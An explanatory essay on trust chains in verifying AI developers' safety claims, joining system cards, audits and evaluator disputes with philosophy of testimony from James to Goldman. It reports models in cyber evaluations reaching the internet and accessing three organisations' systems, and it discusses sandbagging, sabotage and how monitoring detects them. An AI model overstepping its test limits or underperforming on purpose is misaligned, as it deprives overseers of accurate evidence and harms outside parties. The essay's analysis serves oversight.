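# Trust chains in verifying AI safety claims: what must be checked directly and what can be taken on trust

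## What is a trust chain, and what claims travel along it?

A trust chain is the series of people, documents and instruments through which a claim reaches someone who did not check it. Such chains exist wherever knowledge is specialised. Patients rely on laboratories, for example, and passengers rely on aircraft inspectors. In AI safety the chains are long, because a handful of companies build the most capable AI models (the trained programs underneath products such as ChatGPT and Claude) and also run many of the tests on them. Outsiders can seldom check for themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

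An invented example shows the parts. A minister has to decide whether the tax authority may use a new AI model. She reads in a newspaper that the model failed to break into computer networks in safety tests, and this reassures her. The claim reached her in five steps:

1. The minister accepts the claim from the journalist who wrote the story.
2. The journalist accepts it from the developer's system card, where the developer reports that the model completed 3 of 40 simulated break-ins. The developer treats 10 as the danger mark.
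3. The authors of the system card accept the figure from colleagues who ran the evaluation.
4. Those colleagues accept a contractor's word that the test environment, a mock company network, resembles a real one and has no connection to the internet.
5. They also accept the output of a scoring script, a short program that searches the model's answers for a secret phrase and counts 37 of the 40 attempts as failures.

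Each step is a link: a point at which someone accepts a claim from someone or something else. The contractor's word and the script's count sit side by side at the bottom, so this chain has a fork in it, and the figure of 3 needs both to be sound. If the script overlooks successes in which the model wrote the phrase in an unexpected format, the true number might be 12, and nobody further up would notice. (The journalist, meanwhile, has already lost the three successes.)

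A direct check means examining the evidence for a claim oneself, by repeating a measurement, reading the raw records or inspecting the system. An engineer who reads the forty transcripts (the saved records of what the model did) to see whether each attempt succeeded directly checks the scoring. She has not checked the contractor's network, which would require someone to try to reach an outside website from the test machine. If the minister's adviser looks up the system card and finds the figure there, he has directly checked the journalist's source but learned nothing new about the model.

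Deference is accepting a claim because of who makes it, without checking it directly. All five links in the example are deference, including the one to the script, because accepting its output means accepting the work of whoever wrote and tested it. Deference is not necessarily a mistake. The philosopher William James thought most beliefs circulate this way, like banknotes that people could cash but rarely do.

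### The tests, the documents and the outsiders

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The tester gives the model questions or scenarios and analyses the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some evaluations measure ability, for instance at hacking or biology, while others test for bad behaviour such as lying. Every evaluation uses a particular version of the model, a set of tasks, an environment and a method of scoring, and a fault in any of these can spoil the result. Even when a test has no faults, its results may not carry over to other settings, and Alex Mallen of the research nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to be sure they do.

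When a developer releases a model, it often publishes a system card reporting its tests of that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers subjects from biological weapons to model welfare in more than 200 pages. Anthropic ran most of those evaluations in-house, so the card is largely the company's account of its own work, with some outside findings. Developers also revise cards after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, has a changelog showing that the company corrected one score from 70.7% to 70.6% and reworded a commitment. The score change is trivial, but anyone who copied the old figure now has an outdated one.

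A risk report is a developer's written argument, with supporting evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic publishes a system card with every release and risk reports on a separate schedule. Its regular risk reports cover all its current models and the protections around them. Risk reports are still new, and Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for possible future obligations. Anthropic released it with one internal and one independent review. The public version of a report may leave out part of the argument. In its April 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic blacked out text that it expected to help people misuse AI or to give away commercial secrets.

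Outside evaluators are organisations other than the developer that test models or review the developer's claims. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. METR (2026), another nonprofit, reviewed whether the argument in one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report holds. Evaluators negotiate the terms of their work with each company, and these terms differ a good deal.

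An audit is an independent examination of claims or practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. A financial auditor reads a company's books. Under the model Brundage and colleagues propose, an AI auditor would read test logs and board minutes and interview staff. They want each audit to state an assurance level, a grade of how much its conclusion depends on unverified statements by the audited company. The criteria matter as much as the access, because a company might claim only that it thought about safety before deploying its system. In this example from Brundage and colleagues, an auditor could confirm the claim, but the public would be hardly better off.

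### Seven types of claim

What a direct check involves depends on the type of claim. Most claims in developers' system cards and risk reports fall into seven types, though a single sentence can mix several.

The *identity* claim is that the model tested is the model people now use. Developers save many versions of a model, called snapshots, during training. Testers sometimes have good reason to pick an unusual one, since a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly on a biology test whatever it knows. Anthropic therefore took several of its biology scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot without the usual safeguards. The card explains this two pages after stating that Anthropic ran all the evaluations "in this section" on the final snapshot. The two passages may conflict, depending on how much "this section" covers, and a reader can settle that only by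 asking Anthropic.

A direct check would compare the digital fingerprint of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that the testers used with that of the weights used to serve customers. The checker also has to compare the filters and instructions around the model, because two models can have identical weights but different safeguards, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do.

*Test conditions.* The contractor's assurance that the mock network had no internet connection is a claim of this kind, and it has a real counterpart. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that the company's models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company's prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. That was false "due to a misunderstanding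 between us and our evaluation partner", according to a company statement quoted by the trade publication Capacity. Anyone who checked the claim by reading the prompt would have got the wrong answer. The direct check is to try to reach an outside address from the test machine, and to read the network settings and traffic logs.

*Records.* Some claims report what people did or answered, such as how staff responded to a survey or who approved a release. In one exercise for the Mythos 5.1 card, biologists worked with specialists in language models to plan a defence against a fictional crop disease, and seven of nine participants rated the task impossible without the model. To check this directly, someone would need to read the question as it was worded and count the nine answers. They would also need to find out who the nine were, because Anthropic mentions five biologists but doesn't say how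 many specialists took part. For records of a company's conduct, Brundage and colleagues list approval emails, minutes and decision logs among the things an auditor could request. They also list signed statements by management, which can be useful, but accepting one adds a link to the chain without checking the claim.

Measurements, such as test scores, are the easiest claims to quote. A checker can test a score by running the model again on the same tasks or by marking the saved answers by hand. Small choices in the marking or set-up change the score. Anthropic recently updated its version of a virology test that includes images. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the updated version, Opus 5 scores 0.55 and Mythos 5 scores 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and is probably right, but a journalist ranking the two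 models by score would have put a different one first depending on the version.

In another test, the model designs DNA fragments that could get past the safety screening of gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic marking may reject some valid designs and pass some that would not work. Rerunning the test would reproduce the score along with any marking errors, so a checker who wants to know what the score means has to examine the marking criteria.

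Anthropic's report that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 "did not find any instances of sandbagging" (the model deliberately doing badly) is a claim of *absence*. The strength of such a claim depends on how many cases reviewers check and how reliably they recognise the behaviour. Suppose they read 3,000 transcripts drawn at random and find no sandbagging. If it occurs in a share *p* of transcripts, the chance of drawing none is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 1 in 1,000. The clean result is therefore still compatible with a rate of about 1 in 1,000, or about 1 in 500 if reviewers recognise only half the cases they read.

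To check an absence claim directly, a checker repeats the search, examines what it covered, and plants known examples to see how many the searchers catch. After Anthropic found its three internet incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs, US Rep. Casar's office asked which models, dates and kinds of test the review covered, and whether the company could affirm that there were no other incidents. An auditor has to confirm that a company has left out nothing that matters, a general difficulty that Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem.

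*Judgement.* In February 2026 Anthropic put the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 at "very low but not negligible". By September it rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "low rather than very low". These ratings can't be measured with an instrument, so checking them directly means examining the argument behind them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommends a scheme that safety engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. It separates the claim, the evidence, and the arguments that connect them, and anything asserted without justification counts as an assumption. The checker tests each piece of evidence according to its type and then asks whether the conclusion follows.

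This check takes more than the published text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Two competent reviewers with all of that material could still disagree, so the check provides a second opinion but cannot settle the matter.

*Commitment.* Companies also make claims about what they will do. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, commits the company to evaluating its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the findings. When a company makes a commitment, a checker can examine only its wording and whether the company has the means to keep it. The most important check comes later, when someone compares what the company did with what it promised.

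Vague wording makes a claim hard to check. Of the six sample claims by developers that Brundage, Avin and colleagues list, five are promises, and one of these is to act in line with society's interests, which hardly any observation could show a company to have broken. Precise wording can also change. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic first described its promise to write risk reports as covering "all future models" above a certain capability, then corrected this to the original wording, "all future frontier models", which changes which models the company must report on.

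### Checked by me, checked by somebody

The sentence in the minister's newspaper contains several of these types of claim. The finding that the model failed to break into networks is a measurement that includes a judgement, and it depends on the test conditions and on which model was tested. The minister might ask whether she must check this herself or whether somebody must check it, two questions that people often confuse.

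Whether somebody must check a claim is a separate question from whether a particular person must. The first depends on the claim and on what follows if it is false, while the second depends on the person's skills, her access and what she is about to decide, so the answer may be different for a minister, her adviser and an engineer. People confuse these questions in both directions. A minister who cannot inspect a test machine may conclude that nobody needs to, or that it would be unreasonable to insist. A sceptic may tell her that she should not believe anything she has not checked, which would leave her with very few beliefs about AI models or medicines.

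Both questions appear in the literature. Brundage, Avin and colleagues write theirs in the first person: can I, as a user, verify the privacy claims about a translation system? Can I, as a regulator, trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident? *Frontier AI Auditing* addresses the other question, proposing that auditors read the confidential material and publish conclusions that everyone else can rely on. NTIA, a US government agency, takes up a related matter in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), arguing that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed. This covers who must supply the proof, but someone still has to examine it.

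"Somebody checked" is also incomplete unless we know who checked, which claim they checked and when. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic notes that METR's outside testing produced findings consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research is low. That testing supports only this judgement, not the virology scores a few pages away. The minister can't see such differences, because she reads the same newspaper sentence whether an engineer read the forty transcripts or everyone assumed someone else had. She can leave the transcripts to the engineer and still ask the developer who read them.

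## Can a belief be sound if the believer never checked it?

If the minister leaves the transcripts to the engineer, she will believe something about an AI model without having checked it. William James's *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth* (1907), a public lecture, is the classic defence of such beliefs. Its main example is the clock on the wall.

James starts from the dictionary definition that a true belief agrees with reality. To find out what "agrees" means in practice, he asks, as a pragmatist, what difference it makes to anyone's experience whether the belief is true. His simplest case is a starving man lost in the woods who finds what looks like a cow-path and supposes that it leads to a house. When the man follows the path and sees the house, he has completely verified his belief.

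James reckons that for every belief people verify completely, they hold a million that they could verify but don't. Everyone in his audience takes the object on the wall for a clock, although nobody has seen its works, and James times his lecture by it. He counts the belief as indirectly verified as long as using the object as a clock leads to no frustration or contradiction. In the same way, his listeners believe that Japan exists without having been there, because its existence fits with everything else they know.

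"Truth lives, in fact, for the most part on a credit system," William James concludes. Beliefs pass as long as nothing challenges them, just as banknotes pass as long as nobody refuses them. He says we can rely on what others have verified, but somebody must verify beliefs directly "somewhere", or the whole structure collapses like a financial system with no cash behind it.

### What lets a belief pass

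James never lists the conditions under which a belief may pass unchecked, but the lecture contains four:

1. Nothing challenges the belief.
2. Someone could check it.
3. Somebody has directly checked beliefs like it.
4. The thing it concerns belongs to a kind, so that a check on one specimen can stand for the others.

William James argues in *The Meaning of Truth* (1909) that ninety-nine times out of a hundred, we rely on a belief going unchallenged as a practical substitute for completed knowledge.

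A lack of complaints about a belief is strong evidence for it only if a false belief would probably have caused trouble by now. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being false, and that true claims never draw complaints. If a false claim would have drawn a complaint with 90% probability, hearing none cuts the chance that it is false to about 1%. If that probability is only 5%, the chance stays at about 9.5%. People soon notice a clock that runs half an hour slow, because they miss their trains. They might never notice a model that subtly sabotages their work, so a lack of complaints about sabotage is weak evidence that there is none.

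Anyone who says that a belief could be checked should also say who could check it and when. Anyone in James's audience could have climbed on a chair and opened the clock. The minister can't open a developer's test logs, so in her case only the developer, or an outsider the developer lets in, could check. If the developer deletes the logs, they can't check either. James accepts many beliefs about the past that nobody can now verify directly, such as those about Julius Caesar, because past things leave effects that people can still examine, but a deleted test run may leave no such effects.

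The vaguest part of James's account is the word "somewhere". He doesn't say how many beliefs somebody must have checked, how recently, or whether the people relying on the check need to know who made it, so taken literally, his account would require only one verified belief in a million.

James argues that a few checks can support many beliefs because things exist "in kinds and not singly". Someone who has verified an idea about one specimen can apply it to the rest, he says, and will be right in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred. A clockmaker who has opened a few clocks has indirectly checked the one on the wall. But if he misunderstood the clocks he opened, he will apply the mistake just as widely.

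### The seven of diamonds

James meant this as an account of what truth is, not only as advice about when to rely on people. He called the true "only the expedient in the way of our thinking". Other philosophers soon objected.

In *James's Conception of Truth* (1910, first published in 1908), Bertrand Russell summarised James's doctrine as "a truth is anything which it pays to believe". He thought this hopeless as a test, arguing that it is far easier to find out whether popes have always been infallible than whether believing them infallible does good on the whole. He also accused James of confusing a criterion of truth, a sign by which people recognise it, with the meaning of the word. A library catalogue is a useful criterion of whether the library has a book, because consulting it is easier than searching the shelves. But a reader who says that the library has the book means that it is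 on a shelf somewhere, and the catalogue may list books that librarians have lost.

The minister read in her newspaper that the model failed to break in. If the scoring script overlooked nine successful break-ins, her belief is false. The belief also suits her plans, and nobody has challenged it.

G. E. Moore raised a different objection to James in a 1908 address, reprinted in *Philosophical Studies*. He grants that any idea we can really verify is true, since that is what "verify" means, but he doubts that we can verify every true idea. Suppose two whist players disagree, a week after the game, about whether one of them held the seven of diamonds in a particular hand. No bystander saw the cards, nobody's memory is reliable, and someone has since destroyed the pack. Either the player held the card or he didn't, so one of the two ideas is true, but most likely nobody will ever verify it.

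James denied ever making satisfaction sufficient for truth. He held that a belief must also lead to the reality it is about, and he would call it false if that reality did not exist, however satisfying the belief was. He added that a belief often works only because its object exists. He also thought Russell had confused two subjects. The belief that other people exist is about other people, while a pragmatist's account of what makes it true is about the belief. Similarly, someone can define an eloquent speech by its effect on the audience without thinking that the speech is about eloquence.

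James's preface names Moore among several critics he does not try to answer, but the book's closing dialogue deals with the same difficulty, using events in the planet's history that nobody will ever be able to describe. James concedes that only one sort of account of them could be true, and that this truth "virtually pre-exists". Elsewhere he compares an unverified true belief to an heir, whom people rightly treat as one before the executor has divided the estate.

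With this concession, he seems to give up most of what made the theory distinctive. If the event determines which account is true, the whist player's belief is true because of the card he held, whether or not anyone can check it.

Donaldson gives a more sympathetic reading in *What was James's Theory of Truth?*, separating relative truths, which a person can reasonably take to be true on the evidence, from absolute truth, the ideal account towards which opinion would converge. James's remarks about profit would then apply only to relative truths. Donaldson's ideal account also has to organise facts that nobody ever observes, so it covers lost secrets such as whether Richard III killed the princes in the Tower. This works, but it relies on James's view that the world consists of experiences, some of which nobody has, and Donaldson doesn't expect philosophers today to find the theory attractive.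 Russell kept to his own reading, and wrote in *My Philosophical Development* (1959) that he had never been able to understand what else James's words could mean.

Even without the definition, the credit system still explains when people may reasonably rely on one another. In Russell's library, a reader can sensibly trust the catalogue as long as the librarians regularly compare it with the shelves. If her book turns out to be missing, her belief that it was there was false, but she had good grounds for it. In that sense, a belief can be sound even if the believer never checked it. Russell and Moore were right that a well-founded belief may still be false, so somebody has to keep checking the catalogue against the shelves.

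James would not have welcomed this defense of his view. He denied that he had explained only how people arrive at truth, and he complained that critics mistook his definition of truth for a warrant, a way of telling when one has it. His conditions are still useful as a warrant, but they are incomplete. Although James allows that people with more experience are better authorities, his conditions barely cover whether the person making a claim is honest or competent, a subject that theories of testimony address.

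### Taking the banknote to the bank

James gives the comparison with money only a few sentences, but extending it shows where it breaks. An old banknote was a bank's promise to pay the holder in coin. In the minister's case, the note is the claim that the model failed, and the developer is the bank that issued it. The coin is whatever a direct checker would observe, such as the forty transcripts or a test machine failing to reach an outside website. Redeeming the note means making that check. The adviser who finds the figure in the system card hasn't done so, because the card also comes from the developer. He has only exchanged a worn note for a new one from the same bank.

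Redeeming a bank note leaves the bank with less coin for everyone else, whereas checking a claim uses up only the checker's time. When an engineer reads the transcripts and publishes what she found, everyone who holds the claim benefits. The check is well worth the effort for the group, but she alone does the work.

Money also differs from belief in that people's willingness to accept it is a large part of what makes it good. A banknote buys bread as long as the baker takes it, even if the bank's vault is empty, and modern money circulates with no promise of coin. But a model that can break into networks remains dangerous even if everybody accepts that it can't. This is Russell's objection again, and here the comparison with money does mislead.

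In a bank run, customers lose confidence and all demand their money at once. The bank keeps enough cash for only some of them, so the fear of failure can make even a well-managed bank fail. Something similar happens when people discover one bad claim and start asking what else from the same source may be wrong, as Rep. Casar's office did after Anthropic disclosed its internet incidents.

Doubting a true safety claim can't make it false, but widespread doubt can overwhelm the people able to check. Checking depends on a limited supply of trained people, access and saved records. If these run short, outsiders can't separate the sound claims from the unsound ones, and may end up rejecting both or going back to believing both.

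It may be worse if nobody comes to the counter at all, because each holder assumes that another has already been. Game theorists study this problem as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that *n* people read a claim, that checking it costs a reader 1 unit, and that every reader loses 10 units if nobody checks. A reader has no reason to prefer checking to leaving it to the others when the chance that none of them will check is exactly 1 in 10. If each reader checks with the same probability *q*, this gives

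(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.1

and the chance that nobody checks at all is

(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.1^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

The chance that nobody checks the document is 1% with two readers, about 8% with ten, and nearly 10% with a hundred. Each additional reader might check it, but also gives everyone else a reason not to bother, and the second effect is larger. These figures are only an illustration, because real readers differ in skill and access, and some have a private reason to check, such as the recognition a scientist gets for exposing an error. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that somebody has checked a document just because thousands of people have read it.

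If no reader checks a claim, but each takes the others' silence as a sign that they checked it and found nothing wrong, the claim appears to have survived thousands of challenges. James's condition that nothing challenges the belief is useful only if some of the people who stayed silent had checked it.

### New works behind the same dial

James did not apply his argument from kinds to AI models, but people use the same reasoning whenever they apply a test result to a model other than the one tested. The argument is stronger for exact copies of a model than for clocks, because two computers running the same weights, with the same instructions and filters, are more alike than two clocks from one factory. The copies' answers may still vary, because models often choose words partly at random, but a thorough test of one copy is a good guide to the other.

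A test result for one snapshot, or checkpoint, may not hold for the next. The new checkpoint may have the same name and look the same to users, but the developer has trained it further, usually to change how it behaves. Anyone who applies the old result to it is assuming that the further training didn't change the tested behaviour.

Whether two models count as the same kind depends on the claim. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights but not their safeguards, so they are the same kind for claims about what the weights contain, but not for claims about what a user can get out of them. Some of the Mythos 5.1 biology scores come from a "helpful-only" snapshot, which is a fair stand-in for the released model for claims about what it knows, but not about how often it refuses.

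In *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, James says that abstract principles, such as those of arithmetic, hold for every object of the right kind, so if one appears to fail, we conclude that we have put the object in the wrong class. The same reasoning can apply when a test result fails to carry over to a new checkpoint. The result may have been right about the old checkpoint, and the mistake was to class the two together. People may discover that mistake only after the new model has done something the old one did not.

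James's ninety-nine in a hundred can't simply be applied here either. It was a rough guess about everyday life, where people are familiar with the kinds of things they deal with and most mistakes do little harm. One failure in a hundred would be a poor record for claims about catastrophic misuse, and even that would take work to establish. A developer could run the same test on pairs of successive checkpoints and count how often the earlier result holds for the later one. If it held in all of twenty pairs, a true failure rate of about 1 in 7 would still have a 5% chance of producing that result. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 by the same standard would take about 300 pairs without a failure. Developers may save enough snapshots to attempt this, but snapshots from one training run resemble one another, so 300 such pairs would provide less evidence than 300 independent cases.

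## When is it reasonable to accept a report one cannot check?

William James said little about whether the person making a claim is honest or competent. Philosophers discuss that question under the heading of testimony, their term for any report that a person or an institution offers as true, in speech or in writing. A system card is testimony in this sense, and so is a stranger's answer when someone asks the way. (Philosophers disagree about whether the output of an AI model counts.)

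An invented disagreement makes the theories easier to compare. Two outside evaluators have tested the model the minister's tax authority wants to use. Alder, a firm the developer pays, reports that the model cannot break into an ordinary company's network. Birch, a charity whose donors worry about AI, reports that it can. The minister can't repeat either test, and each evaluator benefits if she believes its report.

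### Earned trust and default trust

David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that our trust in witnesses should depend on experience. Nothing about a report guarantees that it matches the facts, but people rely on reports because they have found that they usually do, just as they expect better weather in June than in December. Hume says that a hundred observations on one side and fifty on the other leave us doubtful, while a hundred against one make us fairly sure.

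He also lists grounds for suspicion. Witnesses may contradict each other, be few in number or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with too much hesitation or too much vehemence. Alder and Birch contradict each other, there are only two of them, and both have an interest.

On Hume's view, how far to trust a report whose author profits from being believed depends on how often such authors have been right about such subjects. Few outsiders have checked this for developers' safety claims. To see how much an interest can matter, suppose the minister thinks it 80% likely that a model is safe, and that the developer will certainly report a safe model as safe. If the developer would call an unsafe model safe only 10% of the time, its report raises her confidence to about 98%. If it would do so 80% of the time, her confidence rises only to 83%. If it would call any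 model safe, her confidence stays at 80%. An admission that hurts its author, such as Anthropic's disclosure that its models had got into three organisations' systems, is much better evidence.

The usual objection to Hume is that nobody has enough first-hand experience of reports turning out to be true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains, following C. A. J. Coady, I may need Bill's word to confirm what Alice told me, and then Carly's word to confirm that Bill is reliable. Most people have also personally confirmed very little history or medicine. If trust required a record of personal checks, hardly anyone could learn from other people.

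Coady belongs to a tradition that goes back to Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century critic of Hume. It holds that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. Reid thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when a speaker is unreliable. He compared testimony to sight, which we also trust without first proving it reliable. We couldn't prove it without circularity, since, as Zagzebski (2019) points out in an essay on self-trust, anyone who checks one of her faculties has to use at least one faculty to do it. The engineer who reads forty transcripts is still trusting her eyesight and memory. Tyler Burge, a more recent defender of default trust, argues that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources can generally be presumed to present truths.

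A minister who trusts reports by default can still doubt a developer's, because knowing that the developer profits from being believed may be a reason for doubt. But doctors and shopkeepers also profit when people believe them, so if any interest cancelled the default, it would cover few reports. Someone defending default trust presumably has to ask for something more specific, such as evidence that this sort of interest has distorted this sort of report before.

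A greater difficulty is that the default view can permit someone to believe a report only because she knows too little about it. If the newspaper leaves out that the developer ran its own tests, the minister has no reason for doubt and may believe the report, but she would lose that permission if she learned who ran them. Some defenders reply that hearers must also watch for reasons to doubt, which would at least require her to wonder who ran the tests. Critics still find the view too permissive. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who picks up a notebook dropped by aliens, apparently written in English, and reads that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt this, but also no reason to believe it.

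Elizabeth Fricker takes a middle position. She thinks it is a mistake to ask whether testimony in general is reliable, because people are very reliable about which music they like and much less so about politics. In her view, an adult hearer needs some grounds for thinking that this speaker is sincere and competent on this subject, and must watch for signs of insincerity or incompetence. Fricker exempts young children, who couldn't yet have such grounds.

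Requiring listeners to monitor speakers for signs of unreliability also has problems. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions to her hotel seems justified in following them, though she knows almost nothing about him. Defenders of monitoring reply that she knows a good deal about how people answer such questions. Some psychological research suggests that people are poor at noticing false reports, though other researchers read the evidence differently. A reader of a system card has no face or voice to judge in any case, but she can still notice whether the developer gives the counts behind its conclusions, includes unfavourable results, and answers questions.

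Fricker's position is the most useful of these for the minister, because Fricker would have her judge the particular author and the particular claim. A developer may deserve belief about a score that outsiders could easily reproduce, but much less about what its next model will be like. The views differ less in practice than they seem to, because once the minister knows who profits from a claim, Hume and Fricker would both require her to find out more, and most defenders of default trust would probably agree.

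Suppose that Alder is reliable and Birch is not, but the minister cannot tell. Some philosophers hold that a hearer's justification depends on how reliably the report was produced, so she would be justified in believing Alder but not Birch. Critics find that odd, since she has the same grounds for believing either. Lackey argues that a good testimonial belief requires both that the hearer has some reason to accept the report and that the speaker is reliable. On this view, the minister could act reasonably in believing Birch and still lack a good testimonial belief, because Birch is unreliable.

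### Ninety-nine authors

Scientists are better trained than ministers to check scientific work, but John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that they too constantly depend on testimony. His main example is a physics paper whose 99 authors measured how readily a beam of high-energy light produces "charmed" particles, a very short-lived form of matter.

Building equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The team then split into five groups in different places to go through more than two million photographs. They measured 300,000 events, of which 47 involved charmed particles. The published article was three and a half pages long.

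No single person could have done all this, and Hardwig says that many coauthors of such an article won't know how the team arrived at a given number. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists couldn't have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

Hardwig's argument begins with a layman who believes something because he has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layman's reasons are about the expert. They add nothing to the case for the claim itself, which was just as strong before he had heard of her. It follows that a chain of such appeals is sound only if it ends with somebody who has the evidence. (People in the middle of the chain may need less. In an example of Lackey's, a creationist teacher accurately teaches evolution from a textbook without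 believing it, and her pupils seem to learn it from her all the same.)

Hardwig thinks that someone who refused to believe any report he could not check would end up with crude and poorly tested beliefs, because he would have to judge most things for himself and would judge them badly. He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. In his view, a layman may raise objections but should let the expert decide whether they are any good. He allows an exception when the layman has grounds to think that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laymen, he adds, than to other experts, who can test the arguments directly and will discover the bias.

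That exception covers most of what developers publish about their own models. The minister knows that the developer has an interest, so under Hardwig's argument she has no duty to defer to the developer, although she may still have a duty to defer to someone else.

Hardwig then asks who knows the result of the physics experiment. Suppose one physicist knows that the detector worked and another knows that the group counted the events correctly. A third knows only that both colleagues are right and that the result follows if they are. Either she knows the result "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or the team knows it although no member does. In the 1985 paper, Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader.

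In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig defends vicarious knowledge but argues that it depends on the character of the person trusted. According to Kristina Rolin's *Trust in Science* (2020), he requires a trustworthy scientist to be honest, competent in the field, conscientious, and able to judge the limits of her knowledge. Hardwig accepts that good incentives help but thinks they can never remove the need for good character, because "there are no 'people-proof' institutions".

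The idea that a group can know or report something none of its members knows also applies outside physics. Philosophers often use the example of the UN Population Commission, whose members divide up their research. Its report might contain a statement about the population of the Americas as a whole that no member had evidence for until the report came out. A system card of more than 200 pages probably contains similar statements. When the minister's adviser calls the developer to ask about one, nobody there may be able to vouch for all of it.

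A large team's result can be less reliable than any of the people behind it. If a result depends on 99 separate contributions being correct, and each independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that they all are is 0.99^99, or about 37%. At 99.9% each, it is about 91%. Real teams do better because colleagues catch each other's mistakes and many mistakes don't matter. But for a large team's result to be reliable, its members need to catch each other's mistakes as well as have good character.

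### Knowledge, trust or mere reliance?

Several philosophers think Hardwig underestimates how much evidence scientists have for the reports they accept. As Boaz Miller and Ori Freiman explain in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, these philosophers reply that hearers usually have plenty of indirect evidence. The third physicist may have seen several groups report the same finding, or know that her colleagues' earlier predictions came true. She may also know a lot about how honest and competent they are. On this view, her belief rests on such evidence, so there is no need to suppose that she knows anything without evidence.

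Miller has defended Hardwig against this reply. Scientists sometimes announce discoveries on defective evidence, and to a colleague these announcements look the same as sound ones. Two scientists could therefore have identical evidence about the people they rely on, yet one hears a sound announcement and gains knowledge while the other hears a defective one and doesn't. Nothing the hearers possess explains the difference, so it must lie in the speakers' evidence.

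Miller's argument is hard to answer if the question is who has knowledge. 

In *Believing on Trust*, Klemens Kappel (2014) argues that Hardwig's principle is less bold than it looks. Anything a person knows is true, so if the minister knows that an engineer knows the scoring script is sound, she can infer that it is sound without relying on trust.

Kappel is interested in the common case where team members lack good evidence that their colleagues did their parts properly. He suggests that trust is then a disposition to believe certain sources without working through an inference. Such trust can still produce knowledge if the person who trusts discriminates between sources and responds to signs of trouble. This describes a good research team well but the minister badly, because she has had no practice telling good evaluators from bad ones.

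Edouard Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, denies that science needs trust. Trusting a colleague's report means assuming that she has good reasons for it, while relying on her means assuming only that she can have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on his best hitters, for example, even though they miss more often than they hit. Machery quotes a senior scientist who stopped reviewing a junior colleague's original data after some exciting early results, and later discovered that he had made them up. Machery argues that she doesn't have to give up research or go back to trusting people, because she can rely on collaborators if she chooses them by genuine signs of competence and good intentions.

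Relying on a report carries little risk for someone who can keep asking. Machery's lost hiker follows an unsure stranger's directions and asks again when he meets someone else. The minister, however, has to decide whether to approve the model, and she needs more than Alder's competence and best efforts. Still, the hiker is right to ask again, and the minister went to Birch to do the same.

### When the second opinion disagrees

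The minister should first find out whether Alder and Birch actually disagree about the model. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt, whose work Rolin discusses, as do Miller and Freiman, points out that scientists have to decide how much of each kind of error to tolerate. A test that rarely misses a danger will tend to raise more false alarms. Perhaps the model broke in on 3 of 40 attempts in both evaluators' tests, and Alder wrote "cannot" because 3 is below the developer's danger mark of 10, while Birch wrote "can" because an attacker needs only one success. If so, the minister can decide without choosing between experts. She needs the count, and then she has to judge how much risk the tax authority should accept, which is more her job than theirs.

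If the experts do disagree about the facts, Hardwig grants that a layman has no method for deciding between them, and must suspend belief or settle the matter on some basis that isn't rational. Alvin Goldman is more hopeful. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he describes five kinds of evidence that a novice can use.

The novice may not understand the experts' premises, but she can listen to them argue and notice whether one keeps answering the other's objections while the other does not. If Birch publishes a transcript of a break-in and Alder never mentions it, that counts against Alder. But a quick, confident debater may look better than a slow, careful one.

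She can also ask what other experts think. Goldman warns against just counting how many agree, because how much each additional expert adds depends on how independent that expert is. A guru's followers add nothing if they would repeat whatever he said. Four more firms might agree with Alder only because they all used the same mock network.

Agreement can also mislead when people reach the same conclusion for conflicting reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two detectives who both report that there was exactly one thief, but have different people in mind. Similarly, two evaluators might both call a model safe, one because it lacks the ability to break in and the other because its filters stop it from using that ability. A minister who hears only the conclusion won't notice that their reasons undermine each other.

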